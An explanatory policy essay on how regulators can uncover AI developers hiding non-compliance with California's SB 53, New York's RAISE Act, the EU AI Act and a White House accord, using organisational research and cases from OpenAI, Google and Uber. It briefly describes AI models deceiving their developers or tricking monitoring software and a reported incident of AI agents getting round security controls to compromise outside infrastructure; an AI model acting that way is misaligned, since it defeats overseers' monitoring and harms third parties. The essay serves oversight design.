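# How governments can compel AI developers that hide their non-compliance

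## What hidden non-compliance is and what governments can demand

Hidden non-compliance is when a regulated business breaks a rule while giving the regulator the impression of following it. In AI governance, the regulated businesses are developers, the companies that train advanced general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The rules are a handful of laws and pledges, most of which governments adopted or began to enforce in 2025 and 2026. Under them, developers are mostly expected to provide information: a published safety plan, a summary of what risk assessments found, and a prompt report when something goes badly wrong. A developer can answer truthfully, refuse to answer, or hand over papers that do not match what its staff do. Governments have long experience with refusal, but mismatches are harder to deal with because an official has to discover them before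 any penalty can apply. Hidden non-compliance by developers is a risk to plan for, and has not been established for any company named here.

### What it is not

A developer that openly refuses to follow a rule proves its own breach. Under the final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, no large developer may operate a frontier model in the state from 1 January 2027 without a current disclosure statement on file, which an official can check quickly. In the European Union, the regulator can fine a company simply for refusing an information request (a legal demand for documents or answers), as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

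Honest error is different again, because the statement is false but nobody meant to deceive. SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026 and allows for such errors. It bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. The exemption therefore does not protect a sincere but careless claim, or a plausible claim from someone who knew it was false. A California Assembly committee analysis lists the exemption among the amendments to the bill. The exemption is sensible, since few engineers would sign anything if every mistake were a violation. But it also gives a dishonest developer an obvious defence,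 that everyone involved believed the statement. To defeat that defence, the state needs evidence of what people inside the company knew at the time.

Sometimes the law does not require developers to report a serious event. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not apply to the 2026 hack involving OpenAI's systems. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) quotes a lawyer who described hundreds of AI agents getting round security controls and compromising another party's infrastructure. Under SB 53, developers must report only a "critical safety incident", and most of the definition requires death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. Harm is catastrophic if one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars in damage. A break-in that injures nobody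 and costs less than that is reportable only if the model also deceived its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. The Assembly analysis shows that legislators had narrowed some of these categories to events that cause actual harm. According to Pho, Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called the omission a mistake. A developer that does not report an event outside the definition is not hiding a breach, and the remedy is to amend the definition.

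Lobbying comes earlier, while the rule is still a draft. SB 53 is the narrower successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, legislators left out the earlier bill's requirement for a full shutdown capability, and the final version of SB 53 also dropped a provision letting the Attorney General make detailed rules. Anyone who pressed for such changes may have reduced the state's power more than later concealment could, but they did so lawfully, so a regulator has no violation to detect.

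In practice, these distinctions are hard to draw when only the developer has the facts. Suppose a model tricks the company's monitoring software. The developer's own staff are the first to judge whether the episode materially raised the risk of catastrophe, using logs that outsiders do not see. If they decide that it did not, the developer files no report, and outsiders cannot tell whether the staff judged correctly, made an honest mistake or picked the convenient answer.

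### The forms it takes

The simplest way to hide non-compliance is to withhold a fact. For example, a developer learns of a reportable incident and files nothing, or files a summary that leaves out the worst result. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both let developers redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and the developer initially decides what is necessary. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator who knows to ask for the redacted information can still get it.

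A developer goes further when it writes something false, or something true but presented to deceive. For example, its safety plan might promise that an outside team examines every new model when the team sees only one in three. Both state laws prohibit large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own plans.

In a staged test, a developer might, for example, give the evaluator a tamer version of the model, an incomplete set of records, or too little time with the right model to find anything. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, summarises what evaluators should receive under the EU's Code of Practice. The list may include versions of the model with minimal safeguards, the model's written reasoning, its training data and earlier test results. The code also recommends at least twenty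 business days of access before release. A developer staging a test would start by withholding items from that list.

Undeclared activity never appears in a developer's filings. It could be a training run above the legal threshold, or internal deployment (use of a model inside the company, whether or not it is ever released to the public) that the developer leaves out of its risk summaries. In California and New York the threshold is 10^26 computing operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A company can therefore cross the threshold by repeatedly modifying an older model, and only the company tracks the total.

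Deliberate delay is the hardest form of hidden non-compliance to classify as a breach. In California, a developer has fifteen days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it, and staff can postpone discovery by leaving an alarming log unread or an inquiry unfinished. New York leaves less room for this because its 72-hour deadline runs from when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has. An investigator who finds the log must still show who had seen enough of it to support that belief, and when.

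### Why the evidence sits on the wrong side

The central difficulty is that governments can use legal powers like those in SB 53 only after someone notices a breach. Under SB 53, the Attorney General may sue a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own safety plan. A missing document is easy to notice, but to establish a false statement, an unreported incident or an ignored plan, the Attorney General has to compare what the developer wrote with what it did.

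Outsiders can see only what an AI company publishes. The evidence of what it did is in training logs, test results, internal messages and the memories of staff, nearly all of which the company controls. Investigators normally need grounds for suspicion before they seek this material, but the best grounds are in the same logs and messages. A well-concealed breach therefore doesn't trigger the powers that could expose it.

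What does reach the state has passed through the developer's hands first. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a *summary* of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal deployment, and the assessments themselves stay with the company. The default is one summary every three months, but the statute also accepts another reasonable schedule "specified by the large frontier developer". (In New York the state office has to agree to any change of schedule.)

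A developer's silence is especially hard to interpret. Suppose one developer in twenty files an incident report in a given year. That could mean that one in twenty had an incident and all of them reported it, or that half had an incident and nine in ten of those hid it. The regulator receives the same number of reports in both cases (5% × 100% = 50% × 10% = 5%) and can't tell the cases apart by reading the reports more carefully. To do that, it needs a source of information that the developers don't control.

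Sources disagree about how serious a flaw this is in the present laws. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that SB 53 offers "no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents the same design as a deliberate choice, because AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench the wrong practices, while waiting leaves the public exposed. California therefore trusts companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive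 rules to keep up.

ARI describes the statute more accurately. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services mechanisms to receive reports and a duty to review the ones developers send. It contains no inspection power and doesn't require outside audits, though developers must describe how they use third parties to assess their models. Verification has to come from insiders, journalists and whatever general investigative powers the Attorney General holds under other laws. Ziosi concedes part of this, writing that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. Starting with disclosure is still defensible, because an investigator can at least compare a developer's conduct with its published promises.

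Legislators recognized the problem in one part of the law. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of who is covered. It must consider whether parties other than the developer could verify whether the developer is covered.

### California

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its requirements apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

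A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety plan called a frontier AI framework. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it secures unreleased models against theft, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages risks from internal deployment. The company must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Smaller frontier developers must publish a shorter report, mostly basic facts about the model and its intended uses. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent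 risk of death or serious injury.

SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. A company that keeps its strongest model for its own researchers does not have to publish a report on it, and the state learns about such a model mainly through the confidential summaries of internal risk.

Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties, by bringing a civil action with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under this part of it.

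### New York and the other states

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and the final, amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so its duties do not yet bind anyone. The amendments brought it close to SB 53. The two laws have the same computing and revenue thresholds and the same definition of a critical safety incident, and they require much the same framework and transparency report. The RAISE Act covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York.

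The differences mostly favour the regulator. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in the framework, and the incident deadline is shorter. The disclosure statement identifies the company's owners and three contacts who can answer official questions, and the company must renew it every two years or whenever the information materially changes. Large developers also share the cost of running the scheme. An office inside the Department of Financial Services receives the filings and can write further rules. After notice and a hearing, it can also act against a company that files false information in its disclosure statement. The Attorney General sues over other violations, with higher maximum penalties for repeat ones. However, Davis Polk notes that New York's RAISE Act lacks the Californian law's whistleblower protections.

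New York's new AI oversight office is still in the early stages of staffing and made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November, and that the oversight office, now called DIGIT, has opened registration for large developers. They have until 1 January to register.

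Illinois has since become the third state with a frontier AI law. Like the other two, it centers on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Congress could override all three laws. Newsweek describes a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, though nobody has formally introduced it. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

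### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has a lower size threshold and a wider geographic reach. It applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is headquartered. Its safety duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Kodama and Chen put the threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, unless the regulator grants a waiver. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, and document their capabilities. The Act's definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, so coverage of purely internal work is weak in Europe too.

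The Act states these duties broadly, and a Code of Practice gives the details. The signatories of its safety chapter include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They promise to report serious incidents to the regulator within deadlines that depend on the type of incident: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. With some exceptions, they must also have independent evaluators assess new models. Meta declined to sign and has to show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. The Commission warns in its guidelines that companies in that position should expect more information requests, because officials will know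 less about how they comply.

The European Commission alone enforces the AI Act's rules for AI models, through its AI Office (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). National authorities enforce most other parts of the Act. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers. Neither California nor New York has given a regulator the power to halt a release on safety grounds.

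The weakness in the European rules is the standard they set for reducing risk. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, written in spring 2026, criticizes the Act and the code for not specifying how much a developer must reduce a risk, by what means, or how anyone will measure the result. The criticism is about safety, but it also matters for concealment. If the company decides what level of risk is acceptable, an investigator who obtains every internal document may still be unable to identify a breach. Duties to answer questions and report incidents by a deadline are easier to enforce, because the regulator can say exactly what the company failed to do.

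### The White House accord

The fourth instrument is a pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in a November note. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

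The most obvious omission from SB 53 is an outside audit, so the accord addresses a real gap. But the commitments are voluntary, so a company that hires a pliant auditor, or shows a good one very little, breaks a promise to the White House without violating a statute. The auditors are also due a month before the standards for the controls they might be expected to examine.

### How much anyone knows

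Critics make many allegations against AI developers, but courts have settled very few of them, partly because the rules are new. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and only one official can sue under it. The Commission's powers are four months old, the RAISE Act has yet to take effect, and the accord creates no offence for a court to try. The shortage of judgments so far is equally weak evidence of good behaviour and of successful concealment.

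Confidentiality limits what the public can learn. California and New York both exempt incident reports and summaries of internal risk from public-records requests, understandably, because these documents may describe weaknesses an attacker could use. California's Office of Emergency Services must start reporting annually on incidents from 1 January 2027, and New York's office must start a year later. Both will publish incident data only in anonymised and aggregated form, so readers will not be able to match an entry to a company or to an existing public accusation.

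## How staff loyalty and informal norms weaken formal authority

A law like SB 53 places its duties on a company, and a regulator deals mostly with that company's executives and lawyers. But engineers run the safety tests, product managers set the launch dates, and researchers decide what to write down. An executive can therefore sincerely accept a rule and still head a company that breaks it. Formal authority, the power to give orders under law or an organisation chart, can conflict with informal norms, the unwritten rules that members of an organisation enforce on one another. Scholars of organisations have offered several explanations of why staff so often follow the informal norm instead. Some involve deliberate deception and others do not, which affects both what a regulator will find in the files and whether it can prove a breach.

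### Orders need consent

Chester Barnard, president of the telephone company New Jersey Bell, argued in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) that an order has authority only if the person who receives it accepts it. He thought people accept an order only when they understand it, believe it fits the organisation's purpose, think it is compatible with their own interests on the whole, and are able to carry it out. Most orders fall inside what Barnard called a "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that a person follows without asking whether to. The zone is wider the more the job's benefits outweigh its burdens, so it is narrow for someone who barely wants to stay.

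Suppose a developer's chief executive orders that no team may use a new model until the safety team has finished testing it. Researchers may not know whether a retrained copy of an old model counts as new. They may think the delay will let a less careful rival take the lead, or their bonuses may depend on this quarter's results. The safety team may lack the computing power to finish the tests. For any of these reasons, the order can fail without anyone refusing it, because staff can agree to it in a meeting and then start using the model early.

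Barnard's critics reply that he described power as coming from subordinates and overlooked managers' ability to punish and dismiss them. Managers do have these powers, but they can use them only if they find out about the disobedience. An executive whose staff quietly ignore a rule is in much the same position as the regulator, though with better access to the workplace. Dismissing researchers also harms the company, because its competitors would like to hire them.

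### Policies on paper

Leaders sometimes make little effort to find out whether staff follow official policy. This can happen under decoupling, which means keeping official policies on paper while daily work follows other rules. In the classic account, *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt many of their departments and procedures because outsiders expect them. A company with a safety office looks responsible and finds it easier to raise money, whether or not the office makes anything safer. When official procedures get in the way of the work, close checking would only create a record of the mismatch, so managers check less. They delegate to professionals, state goals vaguely and stop collecting data on results. Meyer and Rowan's examples include hospitals that try to ignore information about cure rates.

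They expected decoupling where methods are uncertain and outsiders struggle to judge the output, and gave research and development units as one example. AI safety work fits that description well because developers and governments have no agreed measure of when a model is safe enough.

Two parts of the theory are awkward for regulators. Outsiders such as accrediting bodies, boards and government agencies help keep up the arrangement by accepting credentials at face value, because this is easier and more stable than inspecting. The insiders may also be sincere. Meyer and Rowan wrote that the confidence people show in such organisations is "in no way fraudulent", and that trusting colleagues to act in good faith may be the best way to get their best efforts. Their essay is theoretical, with illustrations drawn largely from schools and hospitals. It can help a regulator decide where to look,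 but it contains no estimate of how many developers behave this way.

Under SB 53, a gap between a large developer's published framework and its practice is a violation, so a company that discovers such a gap has a new reason, besides embarrassment, to hide it.

### Standards that drift

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, when rubber seals called O-rings failed in cold weather. NASA had known about damage to the seals for years. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers kept making repairs, the shuttle kept coming back, and NASA came to view the problem as an acceptable risk. Reviewers compared the latest damage with what the previous review had accepted, so the standard loosened a little at a time. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance".

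Vaughan found that NASA's engineers and managers had followed the procedure together, and that the procedure had let them carry on. She began by assuming that she was looking at ordinary misconduct, but as she explained in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, the apparent violations turned out to be "completely consistent with NASA rules". The presidential commission that had blamed managers for breaking the rules was mistaken. People often use her phrase "normalization of deviance" to mean that staff got used to breaking rules, which is not quite what she found.

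A developer could drift in the same way. Suppose its framework requires extra safeguards once a model gives "meaningful" help to hackers. Each new model scores slightly higher than the last, and each time staff decide the change is too small to count. After five releases, they clear a model that would have alarmed them at the start. Nobody has lied, and SB 53's good-faith exemption might well cover what the company told the public. A regulator that compares each model only with its predecessor would miss the cumulative change too. Comparing the newest model with the first one that staff assessed under the same wording would expose it.

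### Breaking rules for the company's sake

Other employees knowingly do wrong to help their employer. Umphress and Bingham (2011), in *When Employees Do Bad Things for Good Reasons*, named this "unethical pro-organizational behavior", meaning unethical acts intended to benefit the organisation, its members or both. Bingham's examples include lying to placate customers and shredding documents.

In two field studies, Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010) found that employees who identified strongly with their company were more likely to act unethically on its behalf if they also believed strongly in returning favours. The researchers were surprised that identifying with the company was not enough by itself. They suggested that employees with both traits might be expecting a future reward. The paper is titled *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, and BYU News' *Why employees do bad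 things for companies they love* describes the studies as surveys of hundreds of anonymous workers.

Later work suggests that loyalty matters even less. Dadaboyev, Paek and Choi (2023), in *Do gender, age and tenure matter when behaving unethically for organizations*, pooled 31 samples with 8,861 participants and found an average correlation of 0.188 between identification with an employer and misconduct on its behalf. Identification therefore accounts for about 3.5% of the variation in such misconduct between people. *The Role of Self-Interest in Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior* (2024), another meta-analysis, found that this misconduct had an average correlation of 0.33 with traits and attitudes associated with self-interest, and 0.09 with those associated with wanting to help the employer. The self-interest explanation passed seven of its eight tests, while the helping explanation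 passed two of eight.

These are correlations, so they cannot establish causation. Still, they suggest that a researcher who hides a bad test result "for the mission" often also has a bonus, a promotion or a share price in mind. That is fairly good news for governments, which can change people's incentives more easily than their loyalties.

### How much loyalty silences witnesses

Concealment also needs the cooperation of people who saw what happened but did nothing wrong themselves. *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) describes the best-known experiments on how such people decide whether to report it. Its five studies used small groups of paid online workers.

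In the first study, 83 people said how likely they would be to report seven offences, from taking a dollar out of a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. Those who valued fairness over loyalty were more willing to report (a correlation of 0.28). To try to shift those values, the researchers then asked 142 people to write short essays arguing either that fairness matters more than loyalty or the reverse. On a seven-point scale, willingness to report averaged 4.98 after the fairness essays and 4.47 after the loyalty essays. In a repeat with 151 people, the averages were 4.67 and 4.30. The essays had an effect mainly when the offender was a friend or relative, and no significant effect when the offender was a stranger.

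Another 135 people recalled an occasion when they had either reported someone they knew or kept quiet. Those who had reported rated fairness as the stronger motive (7.98 out of ten, against 4.72 for loyalty), while those who had kept quiet rated loyalty higher (7.55 against 4.51). A further 157 people wrote about either fairness or loyalty among online workers, then saw a typing task that a fellow worker had supposedly botched. The fairness group was more willing to report the worker than the loyalty group was (4.36 against 3.72).

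Participants acted on a supposedly real case only in the last experiment, where they had nothing to lose by reporting and the offender was a stranger. The recollections may partly be excuses, since loyalty is a more flattering motive than fear. Waytz, Dungan and Young conceded in a newspaper article about the research that a five-minute writing task will not make government contractors leak secrets. The effect may also be fragile. In *Conflicting Loyalties*, van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) used very similar essay prompts in two experiments, with 393 and 192 people, and found no significant overall difference between the loyalty and fairness groups in either.

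Better evidence comes from people who had witnessed wrongdoing or waste at work. *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) analysed a 2010 survey answered by 42,020 US federal employees. Of these, 3,770 said they had seen illegal or wasteful activity in their agency during the past year. Within that group, 1,764 had reported it to someone able to act, 1,312 had told nobody, and most of the rest had told only colleagues, friends or family.

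The researchers measured loyalty by asking how much people would worry that reporting might harm their organisation or their relationships at work. For each extra point on the four-point loyalty scale, the odds that a witness had reported fell by about 12%. For each extra point of concern for people outside the organisation, on a five-point scale, the odds rose by 32%. The loyalty result became only marginally significant once the researchers accounted for how frequent and costly the wrongdoing was. Fear of reprisal predicted whether people said they would report in a hypothetical case, but it did not significantly predict whether witnesses had reported.

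Loyalty probably makes witnesses somewhat less likely to speak, but a regulator shouldn't assume it will keep them all silent. Nearly half of these witnesses told someone in a position to act. But they were federal employees with secure jobs and well-known places to complain, and 60% of what they had seen was waste. An AI researcher with valuable shares and a few hundred close colleagues is in a different position, and none of these studies covered anyone like that.

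### OpenAI in November 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff overrode the formal authority of its board in less than a week. OpenAI began as a non-profit and in 2019 created a company that could take investors' money while the non-profit's board stayed in control. Fortune (2023) reported that investors, like employees, had to agree in writing that OpenAI's founding charter "always comes first". On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal power to do so, and a law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI later concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, although Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him.

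On Monday a letter circulated among OpenAI's staff telling the directors that they were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI". InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes the signatories' threat to resign and join a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The letter had about 500 signatures at first and more than 700 by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, had signed by the end of the day. The Associated Press, whose report appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), could not confirm that every signature came from an employee.

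Two things made the threat credible. Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* summarised the letter as saying that Microsoft had promised a job to everyone at OpenAI, so staff could leave without risking unemployment. Many employees also held equity, and press reports at the time described a planned share sale, valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion, that would fall through if the company fell apart. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that investors were also still trying to bring Altman back and that Microsoft had signalled it would not object.

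OpenAI's directors gave in within five days. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet* described Altman and Brockman as back at work by the following Monday alongside the hundreds of employees who had threatened to leave, with a new board in place and an investigation promised.

The board could dismiss an executive, but it couldn't make researchers turn up for work. In Barnard's terms, its order fell far outside the staff's zone of indifference. It is unclear how far loyalty explains the revolt. Friendship, money, anger at a poorly explained decision and fear for their life's work all gave employees reason to sign, and the number of signatures doesn't show how much each motive mattered. One employee later told Business Insider that nobody had really wanted to go to Microsoft.

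The episode is also weak evidence about hidden non-compliance. The staff signed a public letter, whereas concealment depends on secrecy. They were defying their own directors, who, unlike a state, could not fine them or compel them to testify. The episode supports a narrower lesson, that a regulator should not assume a board can carry out an unpopular order just because it agrees to it. The directors' authority may last only as long as the staff want to stay.

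### Two cases of defeating legal process

For hidden resistance to a state's legal process, the better-documented cases come from other technology businesses.

American law requires a company that expects a lawsuit to preserve relevant evidence. Google's internal chat tool deleted one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless someone turned the history on. In litigation over Google's app store, opposing lawyers noticed how few chats the company had handed over. Judge James Donato ruled in March 2023 that Google had left each employee to decide what to save, even those its lawyers had told to preserve evidence, and had not checked what they did. Google had assured the court that it was taking appropriate steps. Donato cited employees who reminded one another that saved chats could end up in court. He concluded that Google had intended to keep evidence from its opponents, and he later let the jury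 infer that the missing messages would have hurt Google's case. The jury found against Google that December.

Two other federal judges criticised the same practice. In August 2024 Amit Mehta, who decided the government's case about Google's search business, wrote that he was taken aback by how far the company went to avoid leaving a paper trail. He imposed no sanction, because Google had already lost on the main issues. In April 2025 Leonie Brinkema, in the case about Google's advertising technology, also criticised the practice but imposed no sanction. Google has said that it worked conscientiously to meet its obligations and produced millions of documents. In 2023 it began automatically saving the chats of employees under a preservation order.

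The software deleted chats by default and employees shared a habit of caution, so no executive had to tell anyone to destroy a particular message. Courts are unlikely to record a much clearer case of an informal norm defeating a formal duty. The deletions came to light because lawyers who knew roughly what a large company's files should contain noticed a gap.

Uber managers gave staff direct instructions for handling official raids. In July 2022 the Guardian and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists reported on more than 124,000 leaked documents, mostly from 2013 to 2017. They reported that Uber had used what staff called a "kill switch" to cut local offices off from company systems during raids at least twelve times, in countries including France, the Netherlands and India. In messages about one raid in Paris, a manager advised employees to try a few laptops and look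 confused when they could not log in. A colleague replied that they had done this so often that the hard part was still acting surprised.

A spokesperson for Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, said that he never authorised anything that would obstruct justice, that the tools protected customers' privacy and intellectual property, and that Uber's lawyers had approved them. Uber said that nobody should ever have used such software against legitimate regulators and that it had stopped in 2017. Journalists drew these findings from leaked documents, and no court has tested them, whereas the three judges did test Google's conduct. If the reports are accurate, the inspectors had all the legal powers they needed and were in the right room, but the staff there knew what was happening, had rehearsed their part, and kept it secret for years.

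### Loyalty to something larger

The Uber leak eventually came from Mark MacGann, who had led the company's lobbying in Europe, the Middle East and Africa and said he shared responsibility for what it had done. Loyalty can also be a reason to disclose, because people can be loyal to a profession, a mission or the public as well as to an employer. Waytz and colleagues therefore proposed presenting whistleblowing as a "larger loyalty".

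van Houwelingen and colleagues tested a version of the idea. They start from Sophie Zhang, a former Facebook employee who leaked a memo about political misuse of the platform and described herself as torn between loyalty to the company and loyalty to the world. Their hypothesis was that people who think more abstractly give more weight to the larger group. In one experiment they told participants that a fellow worker had cheated either 24 hours or 12 months earlier, on the theory that distance in time encourages abstract thinking. Among people who had just written about loyalty, willingness to report averaged 5.09 for the old offence and 4.44 for the recent one. Among those who had written about fairness, the pattern was unexpectedly the reverse, at 4.76 and 5.41. The contrast between the two groups is statistically sound, but each of the differences within a group passes the usual threshold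 only because the researchers used a one-sided test. It is suggestive evidence, and a regulator would be unwise to build a policy on it.

Professional loyalty does make people object. Engineers warned their managers about the cold before *Challenger*'s last flight, but the managers were not persuaded and the launch went ahead. In the federal survey, 1,405 of the 1,764 employees who reported wrongdoing also used only internal channels, while 359 went outside their agency. Dungan and colleagues found that moral concerns predicted whether people reported wrongdoing, but only organisational factors, such as whether the employer had taught staff how to disclose it, predicted which route they took.

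Governments can rely less on employees' commitment to a company's mission than on their professional standards. In the OpenAI crisis, both sides appealed to the same mission. According to the staff letter, the board had said that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with that mission, which nearly every employee evidently found absurd. A researcher who believes the world is safer if their own company builds powerful AI first could hide a failed test and believe they were helping humanity.

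On balance, concealment is hard to sustain when many people with professional standards know about it. But most of their objections will never leave the company, and non-disparagement agreements, which forbid staff to criticise an employer, can suppress some of the rest. How much a conscientious engineer helps a regulator therefore depends a good deal on whether the engineer's warning left a record.

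### When AI agents do the work

All of this assumes that concealment needs people. A company that wants to hide a large training run has so far needed engineers to launch it and keep it going, and somebody to pay for the electricity. Any of them could refuse or talk. The need for consent that Barnard described weakens an order to deceive the government as well as lawful orders.

A company that uses AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, needs the consent of fewer people. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report on internal deployment from the safety organisation Apollo Research, predicted that the most advanced systems would appear first inside the companies that build them. Those companies would use the systems mainly to automate AI research, and particular individuals (or other AI systems) would have privileged access to them.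 When the report came out, Google was using AI to write more than a quarter of its new code. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading developers.

A rough calculation shows how automation could make outside reports less likely by reducing the number of witnesses. In the federal survey, 359 of the 3,770 people who saw wrongdoing, or just under 10%, reported it outside their agency. If each witness at a developer has a 10% chance of going outside and decides independently, the chance that at least one of *n* witnesses does so is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. That is 88% with twenty witnesses, 27% with three, and 10% with one. The true figures for AI companies are unknown, and witnesses do not decide independently. Twenty people who share a strong norm of silence may behave more like two or three. The chance with twenty witnesses would then be below 88%, but automation would still reduce it further.

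An agent can generate a written log of its instructions and actions. If the logs survive, a regulator could learn more about an automated project than about one that people ran by word of mouth, which leaves no record. But the developer controls the logs and decides how long to keep them, and it could delete them quickly, as Google's default setting did with chats after 24 hours. The few people who remain may also not understand what the agents did. An executive could then sign a false statement to the government while believing it was true, and investigators would find no evidence that the executive knew otherwise.

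Stix and colleagues recommend that developers set up a dedicated team to monitor internal use of their AI systems and a separate board to oversee decisions about that use. This would restore some human witnesses to what happens inside the company. It would do little good if the company also kept these groups separate from the actual work, for instance by giving the team a charter and a budget but no access to the systems.

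### Signs a regulator can look for

These mechanisms are not directly visible from outside, but they tend to leave traces in how a company handles its paperwork. Each trace can have an innocent explanation, so a regulator should treat it as a reason to ask more questions.

Unrecorded decisions are the most familiar sign of concealment. An official may find that the file on a model's release contains the approval but no reasons, no dissent and nothing written before the launch date. A young company may just keep few records of any kind, so the official can check how it records decisions about money. If it keeps careful minutes on pricing but none on safety, it has chosen not to record its safety decisions. Moving sensitive discussions to calls or disappearing messages, or copying in lawyers who give no advice, also suggests concealment.

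Next, the official can find out what the compliance staff are able to see. Under SB 53, somebody has to prepare the summaries of internal risk that go to the state. If that person cannot open the test results or the list of models in use, and has to ask the research team for a description, the company's summary is based on that description and not on the records themselves. This is close to what Meyer and Rowan would predict, where an office has qualified staff but no effect on the company's work. Meyer and Rowan also observed that organisations in one industry tend to have similar formal structures whatever they do in practice, so the official should give little credit for a polished framework.

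Exceptions that managers grant orally are harder to spot because the sign of them is a lack of written exceptions. Any demanding rule produces awkward cases. If a developer requires full testing before internal use, releases models every few weeks and has not recorded one exception in a year, then either it plans extremely well or staff are getting permission informally. Officials can investigate by interviewing several engineers separately and asking what they would do if a test were going to overrun a deadline. Staff who follow the written rule will describe a form or procedure, while those who follow an informal one will probably name a person.

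## Writing duties whose breach can be shown

An official who finds an unrecorded exception, or a file with no dissent in it, has grounds for suspicion, but has a case only if a rule required the record or forbade the exception. How hard a duty is to enforce therefore depends in large part on how it is drafted.

A drafter can check a proposed duty by imagining a developer that means to break it secretly, then asking what evidence the breach would leave, who would hold it, whether anyone could alter it, and who would have to prove what.

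Suppose a bill tells developers to "test new models thoroughly" before release. If a company does too little testing, the limited results stay on its own servers, where staff can alter them later, and the state has to persuade a judge that "thoroughly" required more than the company did. If the bill instead tells developers to send the regulator the raw results of six named tests a week before release, the regulator can see when a result is missing. The company can still send faked results, but it has to fake them for specific tests.

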